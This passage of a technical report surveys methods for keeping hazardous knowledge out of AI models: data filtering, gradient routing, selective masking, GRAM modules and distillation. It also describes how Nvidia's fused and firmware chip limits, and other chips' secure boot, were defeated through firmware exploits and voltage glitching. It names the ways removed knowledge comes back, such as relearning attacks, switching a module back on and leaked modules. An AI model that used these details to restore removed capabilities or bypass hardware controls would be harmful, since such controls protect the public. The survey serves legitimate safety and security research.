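Later experiments give different estimates of how much filtering adds. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared how many tokens of adversarial fine-tuning different models needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the hazardous documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a much smaller gap than O'Brien and colleagues found between filtering and their own post-training defences. When filtering removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, the filtered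 model needed 13 times as many as the RMU model. The gap between filtering and RMU also grew with model size.

Model size has a similar effect outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on protein sequence models trained without viral proteins and their evolutionary relatives. Filtering hurt larger models more than smaller ones on viral tasks, and restoring the larger models' performance took more resources.

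*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the absence of information from a filtered model does not guarantee slow relearning. With complete filtering, the weights contain no information about the particular harmful documents, much as Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal would require. But harmless documents may have taught the model most of what it needs to learn the harmful task quickly.

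The paper's experiment relies on how language models relate the words in a text to each other, which is by multiplying two sets of weights called queries and keys. Altering one set and compensating in the other can change the speed of fine-tuning while leaving the model's outputs exactly the same. When the researchers did this to O'Brien and colleagues' models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse. The test covered only 293 updates, far short of 10,000 steps, and an attacker could presumably adjust the weights too. The result still adds to the doubts about using step counts to measure how much knowledge is absent.

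In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) deliberately slowed relearning by training on filtered data and, at intervals, pushing the weights towards worse predictions on medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model trained with filtering alone. The filtered model had never seen the removed text either, so the difference must come from weights that are harder to train on medical text, not from missing information. An attacker may get around this obstacle more easily than a lack of information, for instance by using a different optimizer.

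Filtering also depends on finding nearly every relevant document. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the unwanted capability survives, the developer has to adjust the data and train again at full cost. Methods that act on the weights can often work even when some of the relevant documents haven't been identified.

### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Training works backwards from a model's errors to calculate how each weight should change, and the set of these changes is called the gradient. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight, which is why knowledge of viruses ends up spread through the whole model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each text can change. If *v* is a point in the network and *u* stands for each point that *v* feeds into, then

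routed gradient at *v* = sum over *u* of *α*(*v*,*u*) × routed gradient at *u* × ∂*u*/∂*v*

The multipliers *α* depend on the text. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the model from learning from the text through that connection. The multipliers apply only when the model learns, so they don't affect its prediction.

Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a small model and routed chosen material towards them during training. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. They tested this on children's stories, using those that mentioned forests or trees as the material to remove. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the topic better than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

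They attribute the result to what they call absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the spare neurons, the model also uses those features on similar unlabelled text. This reduces its errors on that text, so there is less pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere in the network.

The method was imprecise on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small region of the model. Deleting that region at first hurt performance on general text even more than on virology. After the model was repaired and then briefly retrained on two virology documents to try to recover the knowledge, its loss (average prediction error) was 0.182 above the original level on virology and 0.032 above it on general text.

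Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, in these steps:

1. In each layer, reserve a small part of the model for biology: one of 32 attention heads (the units that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. On articles labelled as biology, let the whole model make its prediction, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part.
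3. On articles labelled as safe, switch the reserved part off before the model predicts, so that the rest learns to manage without it.
4. On articles without a confident label, train as usual. Shilov and colleagues treated 90% of the non-biology articles this way.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything. The weak filter had dropped only biology articles, while the strict one had also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

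| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking matched the strict filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it made training less efficient, by the equivalent of about 5 or 6% of the computation. Its small lead over the weak filter may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early to match the masked model's general performance, the later part of its relearning curve matched the weak filter's.

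Masking has its clearest advantage over filtering when labels are missing. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filtered model would have learned from all of it. This share was smaller in larger models, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also expect that masking, like filtering, would be vulnerable to knowledge supplied in the prompt.

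### Anthropic's off switch

Masking splits a model into a general part and one removable part. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method with several removable parts, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Technical details appear in a paper by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, beside the layer's main block of neurons. The combined output is

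output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 or 0, for on or off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help with the prediction, and the module always learns from it. Anthropic's summary says that the core is frozen at such moments. In the paper's main experiment, the core also learned from about half the virology batches, because complete freezing makes the model less competent at the subject. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works equally well with or without it.

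The main experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. With one switch for each of the four topics, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, while filtering would need a separate run for each version.

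Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data scores well above zero, because knowing English already helps a lot in predicting a virology paper.

Removing GRAM's modules worked about as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. With half the training data unlabelled, GRAM did better than filtering, reaching a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85. A simpler method is to train one filtered model, then add a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. This did nearly as well as GRAM when all the data had labels. Unlike GRAM's modules, though, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at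 once.

GRAM also resisted a relearning attack about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, mostly failed to resist it. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many, or about 18 times as many as a share of each model's training data. Roland and colleagues say their attack represents a limited adversary, and they expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

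Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both removal and resistance to attack improved with size. Part of the improvement in resistance comes from the test's design, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. The results are also relative ratios, and in their post on the work they warn that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects.

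Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured text prediction, not performance on practical tasks, and nobody yet knows how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

Filtering, masking and GRAM have to be in place before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move knowledge after a model has learned it. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Training on hazardous text updates only a chosen set of removable experts. Training on general text uses only the original experts, so their hazardous knowledge gradually decays. The attention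 weights and other shared parts stay frozen throughout, and it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge they hold.

### Hosted models and released copies

Switching off a module blocks access to its knowledge only while the developer controls the weights. On the developer's servers, software sets *m* for each user, and no prompt can change it. A vetted laboratory could use a version with the virology module on, while everyone else uses a version with it off. To get access to the module, an attacker would have to break into the servers, steal the weights, or pass as a trusted user.

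If the developer releases a copy with the virology module still inside, the recipient controls *m* as well. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's weight from zero to one restored the model's knowledge of that module's subject to the level of an ordinary model, without changing general performance. The recipient needs no training data and almost no computation, so restoring the knowledge is even easier than fine-tuning an RMU model on ten examples. The module is like a circuit that a chipmaker has disabled in the driver.

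Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the modules before releasing a model. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject again, much as with a filtered model. But the developer would probably keep the complete version for its trusted customers, so there would be a file to steal, which filtering does not leave. A leaked module should work in every released copy, because it was trained alongside the same core, unless the developer had changed the core since. Restoring each copy would then require only downloading the module, which in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each.

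In a July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Anthropic named modular training among the methods that might make such models safer. Any safety gain from this method can only apply to copies without the modules.

### Distilling into a fresh model

A developer whose model already has the knowledge can use a third route, distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has undergone unlearning, the student copies its ordinary behaviour and has little chance to pick up knowledge the teacher no longer shows.

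Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether a model must start from random weights for a removed capability to be hard to relearn. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, but it still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and was trained to give the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave the same and still differ greatly in what a little fine-tuning will recover.

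In practice, developers don't have a perfectly filtered teacher, so Lee and colleagues used models that had undergone unlearning as teachers. Distillation slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, and some students came close to a model retrained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor, as in an arithmetic test where RMU was meant to remove only multiplication and division but had also damaged addition and subtraction.

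Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

student weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* · *β* × random noise

The student is the unlearned model when *α* is 0, and a newly initialized model when *α* and *β* are both 1. Raising *α* slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

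That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the computation per step, which would bring the total to roughly 80–107% of retraining. The saving in labels is much more certain, since UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

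Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion parameters, for the WMDP tests. UNDO slowed relearning of biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. But it lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods reached a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

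The cost matters less to companies that already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run. They could unlearn the hazardous knowledge from the large model first and, for little extra money, get a small model that is more resistant to relearning it. The large model would still relearn the knowledge quickly, so they could release only the small one.

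## Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a cut-down AI chip restored in 2026

The CMP 170HX is a cryptocurrency-mining card that Nvidia began selling in September 2021. It uses the same silicon die, the GA100, as the A100, which was then Nvidia's top data-centre AI chip. Nvidia left most of the A100's circuits and memory in place and relied on fuses, firmware and a few missing board parts to make them unusable. Filtering and distillation, by contrast, keep hazardous knowledge out of the copy of a model that people receive. In 2026 outsiders restored much of what Nvidia had disabled, first with software and then by burning more fuses. This is the closest case to a real test of fuse-based removal, although Nvidia's aim was to separate two markets, not to improve safety.

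### What Nvidia disabled

Mining Ethereum takes fast memory and integer arithmetic. It needs very little floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers) and hardly any data exchange between cards. AI work depends heavily on both, so Nvidia could make the card a poor AI chip without harming miners. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* says Nvidia wanted miners to buy these cards and leave its GeForce graphics cards to gamers. The card also gave Nvidia a use for imperfect chips. Tom's Hardware says it used GA100 dies that had fallen short of the A100's quality requirements.

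The table compares the card with the A100. A TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and multiprocessors are the repeated blocks that do a chip's arithmetic. PCIe links a card to its host computer through parallel lanes, and each generation doubles the speed of a lane. NVLink is Nvidia's faster link between cards.

| Function | CMP 170HX as sold | A100 | What enforced the limit |
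|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 or 10 GB | 40 or 80 GB | Fuse values that firmware applied |
| Multiply-and-add on 32-bit numbers | 0.39 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS | Fuse values that firmware applied |
| Multiprocessors | 70 | 108 | Fuses |
| Speed of each PCIe lane | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Firmware up to generation 2, probably fuses beyond it |
| PCIe lanes | 4 | 16 | Missing board parts |
| NVLink | None | Yes | Fuses and missing board parts |
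| Memory error correction, and sharing one card among several users | Off | Yes | Fuses or firmware (accounts do not settle which) |

*Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), from the Taiwanese site King of Computer Media (KOCPC), has the fullest description of how the fused limits were enforced. The firmware that applied them ran on a secure coprocessor, a small processor inside the chip that runs code signed by Nvidia. Nvidia calls these coprocessors Falcons, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* lists their jobs as secure firmware tasks, start-up and power management. King of Computer Media also reports that Nvidia described the limits as irreversible.

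The card's link to the host computer is probably four lanes of PCIe 1.0, though published specifications disagree. TechPowerUp lists four lanes of PCIe 4.0, while King of Computer Media lists a single lane of PCIe 1.0 with a bandwidth of 1 GB per second. That bandwidth matches four lanes of PCIe 1.0, and the same article says that 12 of the 16 lanes lack parts on the board, which leaves four. An owner's measurement of 0.85 GB per second is also consistent with four lanes of PCIe 1.0. The A100's link is 32 times as fast, with four times as many lanes, each eight times as fast.

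### Avoiding the throttled instruction

The hardware blogger niconiconi made that measurement on an 8 GB card in October 2023 and reported it in *All GB/s without FLOPS*. By then Ethereum had stopped relying on mining, and mining farms in China that had closed were selling the cards for $400 to $500.

The blogger found that Nvidia's arithmetic limit mainly affected the fused multiply-add, an instruction that calculates *a* × *b* + *c* in a single step and counts as two operations. Most numerical software uses it constantly, including the programs that do the matrix multiplication that makes up most of a language model's work. Using this instruction on 32-bit numbers, the card reached only 0.39 TFLOPS, slower than a graphics card from 15 years earlier.

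Separate additions and multiplications reached 6.29 TFLOPS. This looked like a milder limit to niconiconi, whose testing program put the card's unrestricted peak at 25 TFLOPS. The program seems to have assumed twice as many arithmetic units as the chip has, however. TechPowerUp lists 4,480 for the 10 GB version, or 64 in each of 70 multiprocessors. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, the peaks should be

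separate operations: 4,480 × 1.41 billion × 1 = 6.3 TFLOPS

fused multiply-adds: 4,480 × 1.41 billion × 2 = 12.6 TFLOPS

On these figures, Nvidia left separate 32-bit operations at full speed and cut the fused instruction to 1/32 of its normal rate.

An owner could therefore get round the limit by rewriting a program to multiply and add in two steps. In FluidX3D, a fluid simulator, this took a change to two lines of code and raised the speed from 2,276 million to 7,684 million grid cell updates per second, 90% of what an A100 manages. The gain was so large because fluid simulation depends mostly on memory speed, which Nvidia had kept high for miners. The throttle had not slowed niconiconi's own electromagnetic field simulator, because it does so little arithmetic.

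The trick was much less useful for AI. A large matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so even 6.3 TFLOPS would hold it back. Many programs also depend on libraries that use the fused instruction throughout and are hard for an owner to change. Splitting the instruction also changes how results are rounded. Rewriting software couldn't restore the missing memory or speed up the slow links. niconiconi thought altered firmware was unlikely to bypass those limits, because the card accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. The review described the card as useless for the vast majority of applications.

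### The software unlock

In June 2026, Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which describes a way to lift several of the limits without altering the signed firmware. He found a memory-safety flaw, a mistake in how a program handles data in memory, in code that Nvidia had signed for the secure coprocessor. The signature check accepted the code because it was genuine, and exploiting the flaw gave Pry the highest level of privilege on the coprocessor. According to King of Computer Media, he didn't need Nvidia's signing keys, a debugging connection or access to the inside of the card.

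Pry made the chip use different values in place of the ones burned into its fuses, which he left unchanged. This restored the throttled arithmetic, exposed more memory and doubled the speed of each PCIe lane. On a 10 GB card, he confirmed that the extra memory was real by writing different data to every address across 80 GB and reading it all back.

A community project called CMPUnlocker turned this kind of attack into a tool that other owners could run. Tom's Hardware reports that by August it had increased the memory on 8 GB cards to 64 GB and on 10 GB cards to 40 GB. According to King of Computer Media, the new settings survive a reset and a driver reinstall, so owners need to apply them only once.

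Some accounts exaggerate how much arithmetic speed was restored. King of Computer Media says that 32-bit throughput rose from 0.39 to 94 TFLOPS and calls this a 31-fold increase, but 31 times 0.39 is about 12. The correct figure is almost certainly 12, since a full A100 reaches only 19.5. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum with results from eight unlocked cards, also supports it, reporting 12.6 TFLOPS. On 16-bit numbers those cards reached 162.7 TFLOPS, presumably with their tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers stayed at 44.1 trillion operations per second, so software had apparently not removed that limit.

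The unlock left several other limits in place. Pry found no way to get PCIe 3.0 or faster, and he suspected that a fuse controlled some of the required settings. He couldn't turn on the memory's built-in error correction either. CMPUnlocker also left NVLink off, along with the function that divides one card among several users. Twelve PCIe lanes still lacked their board parts, which software can't supply but an owner could solder on. Pry said he had found no way to remove the remaining limits, but he did not claim that they were unbreakable.

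Buyers also took a risk, because Nvidia had disabled some memory for being faulty and some only to make a cheaper product, and an owner can't tell which before unlocking it. DonanımHaber's *100 dolarlık Nvidia ekran kartı yeniden doğdu*, a Turkish report, says that 10 GB cards with Samsung memory became unstable at 80 GB, while cards with SK Hynix memory were steadier at 64 GB. Some users got more reliable results at 32 or 40 GB. The report also puts the memory speed of unlocked cards at 700 to 800 GB per second, far below the 1,355 GB per second that niconiconi measured on an unmodified card. The cause is unclear.

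In the cost formula, the work by Pry and the tool's developers was the fixed cost, and the marginal cost became little more than the price of a card. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of used cards rose from around $250 to over $1,000 when news of the unlock spread. The cheapest 80 GB A100s cost about $11,500 at the time.

The firmware limits had lasted almost five years, but that may be weak evidence that they were strong. Few people had much reason to attack a $250 mining card until a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, made its hidden memory valuable. People would probably have attacked the same locks much sooner on a new, expensive AI chip.

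### Writing the fuses

In November 2026, a researcher who publishes under the name Kate changed the fuses themselves. She used fault injection, which researchers also used against the RP2350 microcontroller. She briefly disturbed the supply voltage during start-up, which made the chip accept new fuse settings that Nvidia had meant to lock out.

Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* says that the GA100 has 16,384 fuse bits, which cover sections of memory, individual multiprocessors, the links and the video circuits. It says the main component in Kate's equipment costs about $8. She had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, design the circuit board, so an AI system did part of the specialized, one-time work needed to develop such an attack.

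Kate reported results for ten cards. Nine reached the full 80 GB of memory, and the tenth had 64 GB that worked. The cards had between 120 and 126 working multiprocessors, up from the 70 that Nvidia had left on and more than the 108 in a retail A100. The die has 128, but Nvidia turns on fewer so that it can sell chips with a few defects as A100s. Kate left any blocks that the factory had marked as defective turned off.

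Reports disagree about how much memory each version of the card contains. The width of the memory connection may explain some of the figures. High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks, each with a connection 1,024 bits wide, and niconiconi's 8 GB card had a total width of 4,096 bits, which implies four active stacks. If each stack holds 16 GB, software that exposes all the memory in four stacks gives 64 GB, and turning on a fifth gives 80 GB. This would explain why CMPUnlocker stopped at 64 GB on 8 GB cards and why one of Kate's cards, perhaps with a faulty stack, did too. The 10 GB cards are harder to explain. Tom's Hardware traces them to the 40 GB A100, which fits CMPUnlocker's 40 GB limit on them but not the 80 GB that Pry reportedly confirmed on one.

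In one test of 16-bit arithmetic, a restored card reached 85.9 TFLOPS, 18% more than a retail A100's 72.5. The extra multiprocessors would account for 11 to 17 percentage points of that lead. Some headlines called the restored card faster than an A100 based on this test alone. The test did not use the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI software, so it doesn't show whether the restored card would beat an A100 on a language model.

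Reports also conflict on which other functions work. Tom's Hardware says that Kate's best card runs at PCIe 4.0 speed "with the full feature set". The Russian site iXBT, in *Плата за $8 позволила превратить видеокарту Nvidia с 8 ГБ доступной памяти* (2026), lists NVLink and the sharing function among those she restored on one card. But according to TechRadar, Kate marked the sharing function, error correction and the video circuits as untested. TechRadar adds that she hasn't finished the board work NVLink needs, and that PCIe 4.0 also needs hardware changes. TechRadar's version is more convincing because it says what remains to be done for each function and because the board is missing NVLink parts, so it's safest to treat NVLink as unrestored.

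NVLink matters because a restored card suits some AI work much better than other work. At two bytes per parameter, 8 GB of memory holds the weights of a model with up to 4 billion parameters, and 80 GB holds up to 40 billion. A restored card could therefore run fairly large models on its own. Training a frontier model requires many chips that constantly exchange data, and the card's slow links still hinder that. The person who posted the benchmarks on Nvidia's forum hoped to run a model with more than a trillion parameters by combining unlocked cards with four small desktop AI computers. The expected speed of about 17 tokens per second for one user came from an AI model's simulation, and the poster called the plan a gamble.

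Kate's method takes much more time and labor per card than the software unlock. Each card needs physical work on the board and separate tuning, which take between one and 48 hours, although much of that may be waiting that needs no attention. A mistake can ruin a card, since nobody can restore a blown fuse. Owners still need CMPUnlocker so that the driver can use the restored functions. By then the price of a card had risen to between $2,500 and $3,000, compared with $20,000 or more for an 80 GB A100 in the same format.

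All these results come from one researcher's ten cards. Kate told Nvidia about the flaw before publishing, and went public because someone else had found it independently. That second discovery suggests that the attack doesn't depend on one person's skill. Nvidia had not commented publicly when TechRadar reported the work, and it can do little about cards already sold because the flaw is in the silicon.

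### Firmware between the fuse and the function

Pry's attack shows that a fuse can enforce a limit only if the firmware that interprets it is secure. Under a microscope, the fuses on an unlocked card would show the same pattern as when the card left the factory, although several of the limits they set no longer applied.

A fix from Nvidia wouldn't necessarily help. Device owners usually install security fixes because they want their devices to be secure, but here the owner is the attacker and would rather keep the flawed firmware. Nvidia's signature on that firmware remains valid, so a fix works only if the chip can reject old versions and the owner can't disable that check.

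Most of the limits that withstood the software attack involved something a program couldn't change, such as missing parts or a fuse that seems to act without going through firmware. Anyone with a soldering iron and some skill can add missing parts, so leaving them out is not a strong defence. But the parts have to be added to every card, so the work grows with the number of cards instead of being done once.

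The same kind of coprocessor does more important work on newer chips. King of Computer Media points out that Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips rely on privileged firmware to protect customers' data and model weights from other users of the same machine. A similar flaw there could break that protection. Pry showed the flaw on an older generation, so his result doesn't show that the newer firmware has failed, but it is a reason to examine that firmware closely.

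### Fuses that can only restrict

Kate's result exposes a different mistake in the GA100, where Kate says an operator can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses". Kate argues that in any secure design, blowing a fuse should never add functions to the chip. A designer can ensure this because a blown fuse stays blown. An attacker who learned to blow fuses then could not use them to restore functions.

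The rule has a simple mathematical form. If *b* is the set of blown fuses and *P*(*b*) is the set of functions they permit, then

if *b* ⊆ *b*′, then *P*(*b*′) ⊆ *P*(*b*)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Adding blown fuses to *b* must never add functions to *P*.

Suppose two fuses set how much memory a chip can use, where an intact fuse counts as 0 and a blown one as 1.

| Fuses | Unsafe design | Safe design |
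|---|---|---|
| 00 | 8 GB | 80 GB |
| 01 | 8 GB | 40 GB |
| 10 | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| 11 | 80 GB | 8 GB |

Both designs let the manufacturer sell the same three products. In the unsafe design, someone with an 8 GB chip can burn the remaining fuses and get 80 GB. In the safe design, an 8 GB chip has no intact fuses left, and burning a fuse on a 40 GB chip only reduces its memory.

Manufacturers may still have reasons not to follow the rule. It prevents them from burning a fuse to upgrade a chip later or to correct a limit they set by mistake. It also leaves every function enabled until the factory programs the chip, so chips stolen before then would have no restrictions. An export regulator might worry about such theft, but a factory can guard one production line more easily than it can guard every chip it has sold.

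The rule would have limited what Kate could gain, but it would not have stopped Pry, whose attack burned no fuses. A chip with good fuses but weak firmware would still have been vulnerable to the software unlock that came five months earlier.

### The half-speed limit on GeForce cards

By October 2026, developers had used the kind of flaw that Pry described to remove a speed limit from much more common cards. Tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results, either in 16 bits or, for better accuracy, in 32 bits. On GeForce cards in the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, Nvidia ran the 32-bit addition mode at half speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* notes that Nvidia did not apply this limit to its professional cards from the first two of those generations. Settings that only privileged firmware could change enforced the limit, and the flaw let owners change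 them.

Removing the limit doubles the peak rate, but the gains in use are smaller.

| Card and test | Gain after unlocking |
|---|---|
| RTX 4090, peak tensor rate | 100% (165.6 to 331.6 TFLOPS) |
| RTX 4090, 16-bit matrix multiplication | 12–34% |
| RTX 3090 Ti, 16-bit matrix multiplication | 35% or 80%, depending on the number format |
| RTX 3060, 16-bit matrix multiplication | About 80% |
| RTX 30 series, language model reading a prompt | 14–36% |
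| RTX 30 series, language model writing an answer | About none |

Power is one reason for the gap. A card that already runs near its power limit can't use all of the restored speed, and owners who capped an RTX 3090 at 225 watts saw gains of only 25% in matrix multiplication. Memory also limits the gain when a language model generates text. When the model processes a prompt, it handles many tokens at once, so it uses each weight fetched from memory in many calculations. When it generates an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each one. The tensor cores then spend most of their time waiting for memory, so doubling their speed makes almost no difference.

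Most of these figures come from individual owners with one or two cards, running under different power limits, so they are at best a rough guide. They still show that restoring a chip's function can fall well short of restoring its capability. A regulator who looked only at the peak rate would think these cards had become twice as good at AI, but someone using one to run a chatbot might not notice the answers appearing any faster.

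The first unlocking tools worked mainly on Linux and required some technical skill. A later one runs from a USB stick before Windows starts, and its developer measured a 65% gain in 16-bit arithmetic on a laptop's RTX 4060, according to Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows*. Turning off the power erases the change, so the owner has to run the tool at every startup. The tool does not support the newer RTX 50 series, and the developer of one of the earlier projects thinks this approach cannot unlock Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips.

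## Physical attacks on fuses and secure boot in other chips

Security researchers had been disturbing the supply voltage of other chips for years before Kate did it to the CMP 170HX, and they have published more about their methods, equipment and costs. They mostly targeted car computers and microcontrollers, which rely on fuses and startup checks much as AI chips do.

Someone who holds a chip can attack a restriction stored in fuses in four ways, roughly from easiest to hardest:

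1. Skip a check, by making the chip ignore the fuse at the moment it should act on it.
2. Read a stored bit, which is useful if the fuses hold a secret key.
3. Write a bit, by blowing more fuses or repairing a blown one.
4. Rebuild a missing circuit, by adding or reconnecting wiring inside the chip.

### A hidden bootloader in Nvidia's Tegra X2

Nvidia's Tegra X2 combines several processors and a graphics unit on one chip. Nvidia put it in driving computers for Tesla cars, and Mercedes and Hyundai used it in their infotainment systems. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how researchers ran their own code, with the highest level of privilege, on the processor that starts the chip.

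The first program this processor runs is built into the silicon. The researchers could read only part of it, and there they found a bootloader (a program that loads other programs) meant only for Nvidia's own testing. It accepts code over a serial cable and runs it after verifying a checksum, which catches transmission errors but doesn't prove who wrote the code. Nvidia relied on fuses to disable this bootloader in the chips it sold.

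Each time the chip starts, its built-in program reads the fuses to check whether the chip is in failure-analysis or preproduction mode. Chips that Nvidia has sold are in neither mode, so the program moves on to the normal signed software. This decision depends on branch instructions, which determine what code the processor runs next. The researchers briefly shorted the supply voltage to ground just as the processor reached this point, which made it take the wrong branch and start the bootloader.

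The fuses stayed as Nvidia had set them. According to the researchers' analysis, the error occurred when the processor acted on the fuse values, and an error at either of two branch instructions would have been enough. The chip has to act on these values again at every start, so an attacker can keep restarting it until the error occurs.

The researchers used cheap equipment. They soldered a transistor to the board to short the power supply, and controlled its timing with a small development board and a PC. They spent most of their effort finding the right supply line and the right moment, with some help from leaked source code for an older Tegra chip. Their first search took about eight hours to produce two successes. Once they had narrowed the timing, the attack always took less than ten seconds and usually less than two.

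The effect lasts only until the next restart. But the researchers point out that a small circuit left inside the device could repeat the attack automatically at every restart, as a commercial add-on already did for the Nintendo Switch, which uses the earlier Tegra X1. Each additional device would then need one small circuit and some soldering.

The attack also exposed the rest of the built-in program, which has room for 63 keys, one for each company that builds products around the chip. These companies use the keys to protect data they burn into fuses at the factory. Since the program is part of the silicon, every Tegra X2 presumably contains the same keys, so an attacker would have to extract them only once.

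Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it affected the Tegra X2 and earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For products already designed around the older chips, it suggested covering sensitive parts of the board with epoxy and metal shields, although an attacker who needs only one chip could move it to another board. The researchers also found that the leaked code for a revised Tegra X1 already contained most of the known software defences, such as checking a condition twice. The X2 lacked them, even though people at Nvidia knew how to make the attack harder.

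### Heated seats in Tesla cars

Later Tesla infotainment computers use an AMD processor, and *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on one. Tesla installs some hardware, such as rear-seat heaters, in every car of a model and charges owners to turn it on. The researchers used inexpensive equipment to disturb the voltage of AMD's secure processor, which checks the computer's startup software. They could then run their own software and turn on the seat heaters without paying.

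The flaw is in the AMD chip, so Tesla could not fix it with a software update. Much like the CMP 170HX's hidden memory, the seat heaters were working hardware that the owner already had and lacked only permission to use.

### The RP2350 hacking challenge

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to recover a 128-bit secret from the antifuse memory of its RP2350 microcontroller. Secure boot and a read lock protected the secret. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. According to *Security through Transparency*, the company then received four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

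Conditions were somewhat easier than in a finished product, because the organizers made a test board with convenient access to the chip's power and clock lines (Keysight, *Security Highlight*, 2025). But the chip had defences the Tegra X2 lacked, including detectors that halt it when the voltage changes suddenly and a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps. *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the equipment for each attack.

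| Attacker | What the attack did | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Made the chip read the wrong security settings | Voltage equipment and a modified chip |
| Marius Muench | Made the chip skip an instruction and run unsigned code | Voltage equipment |
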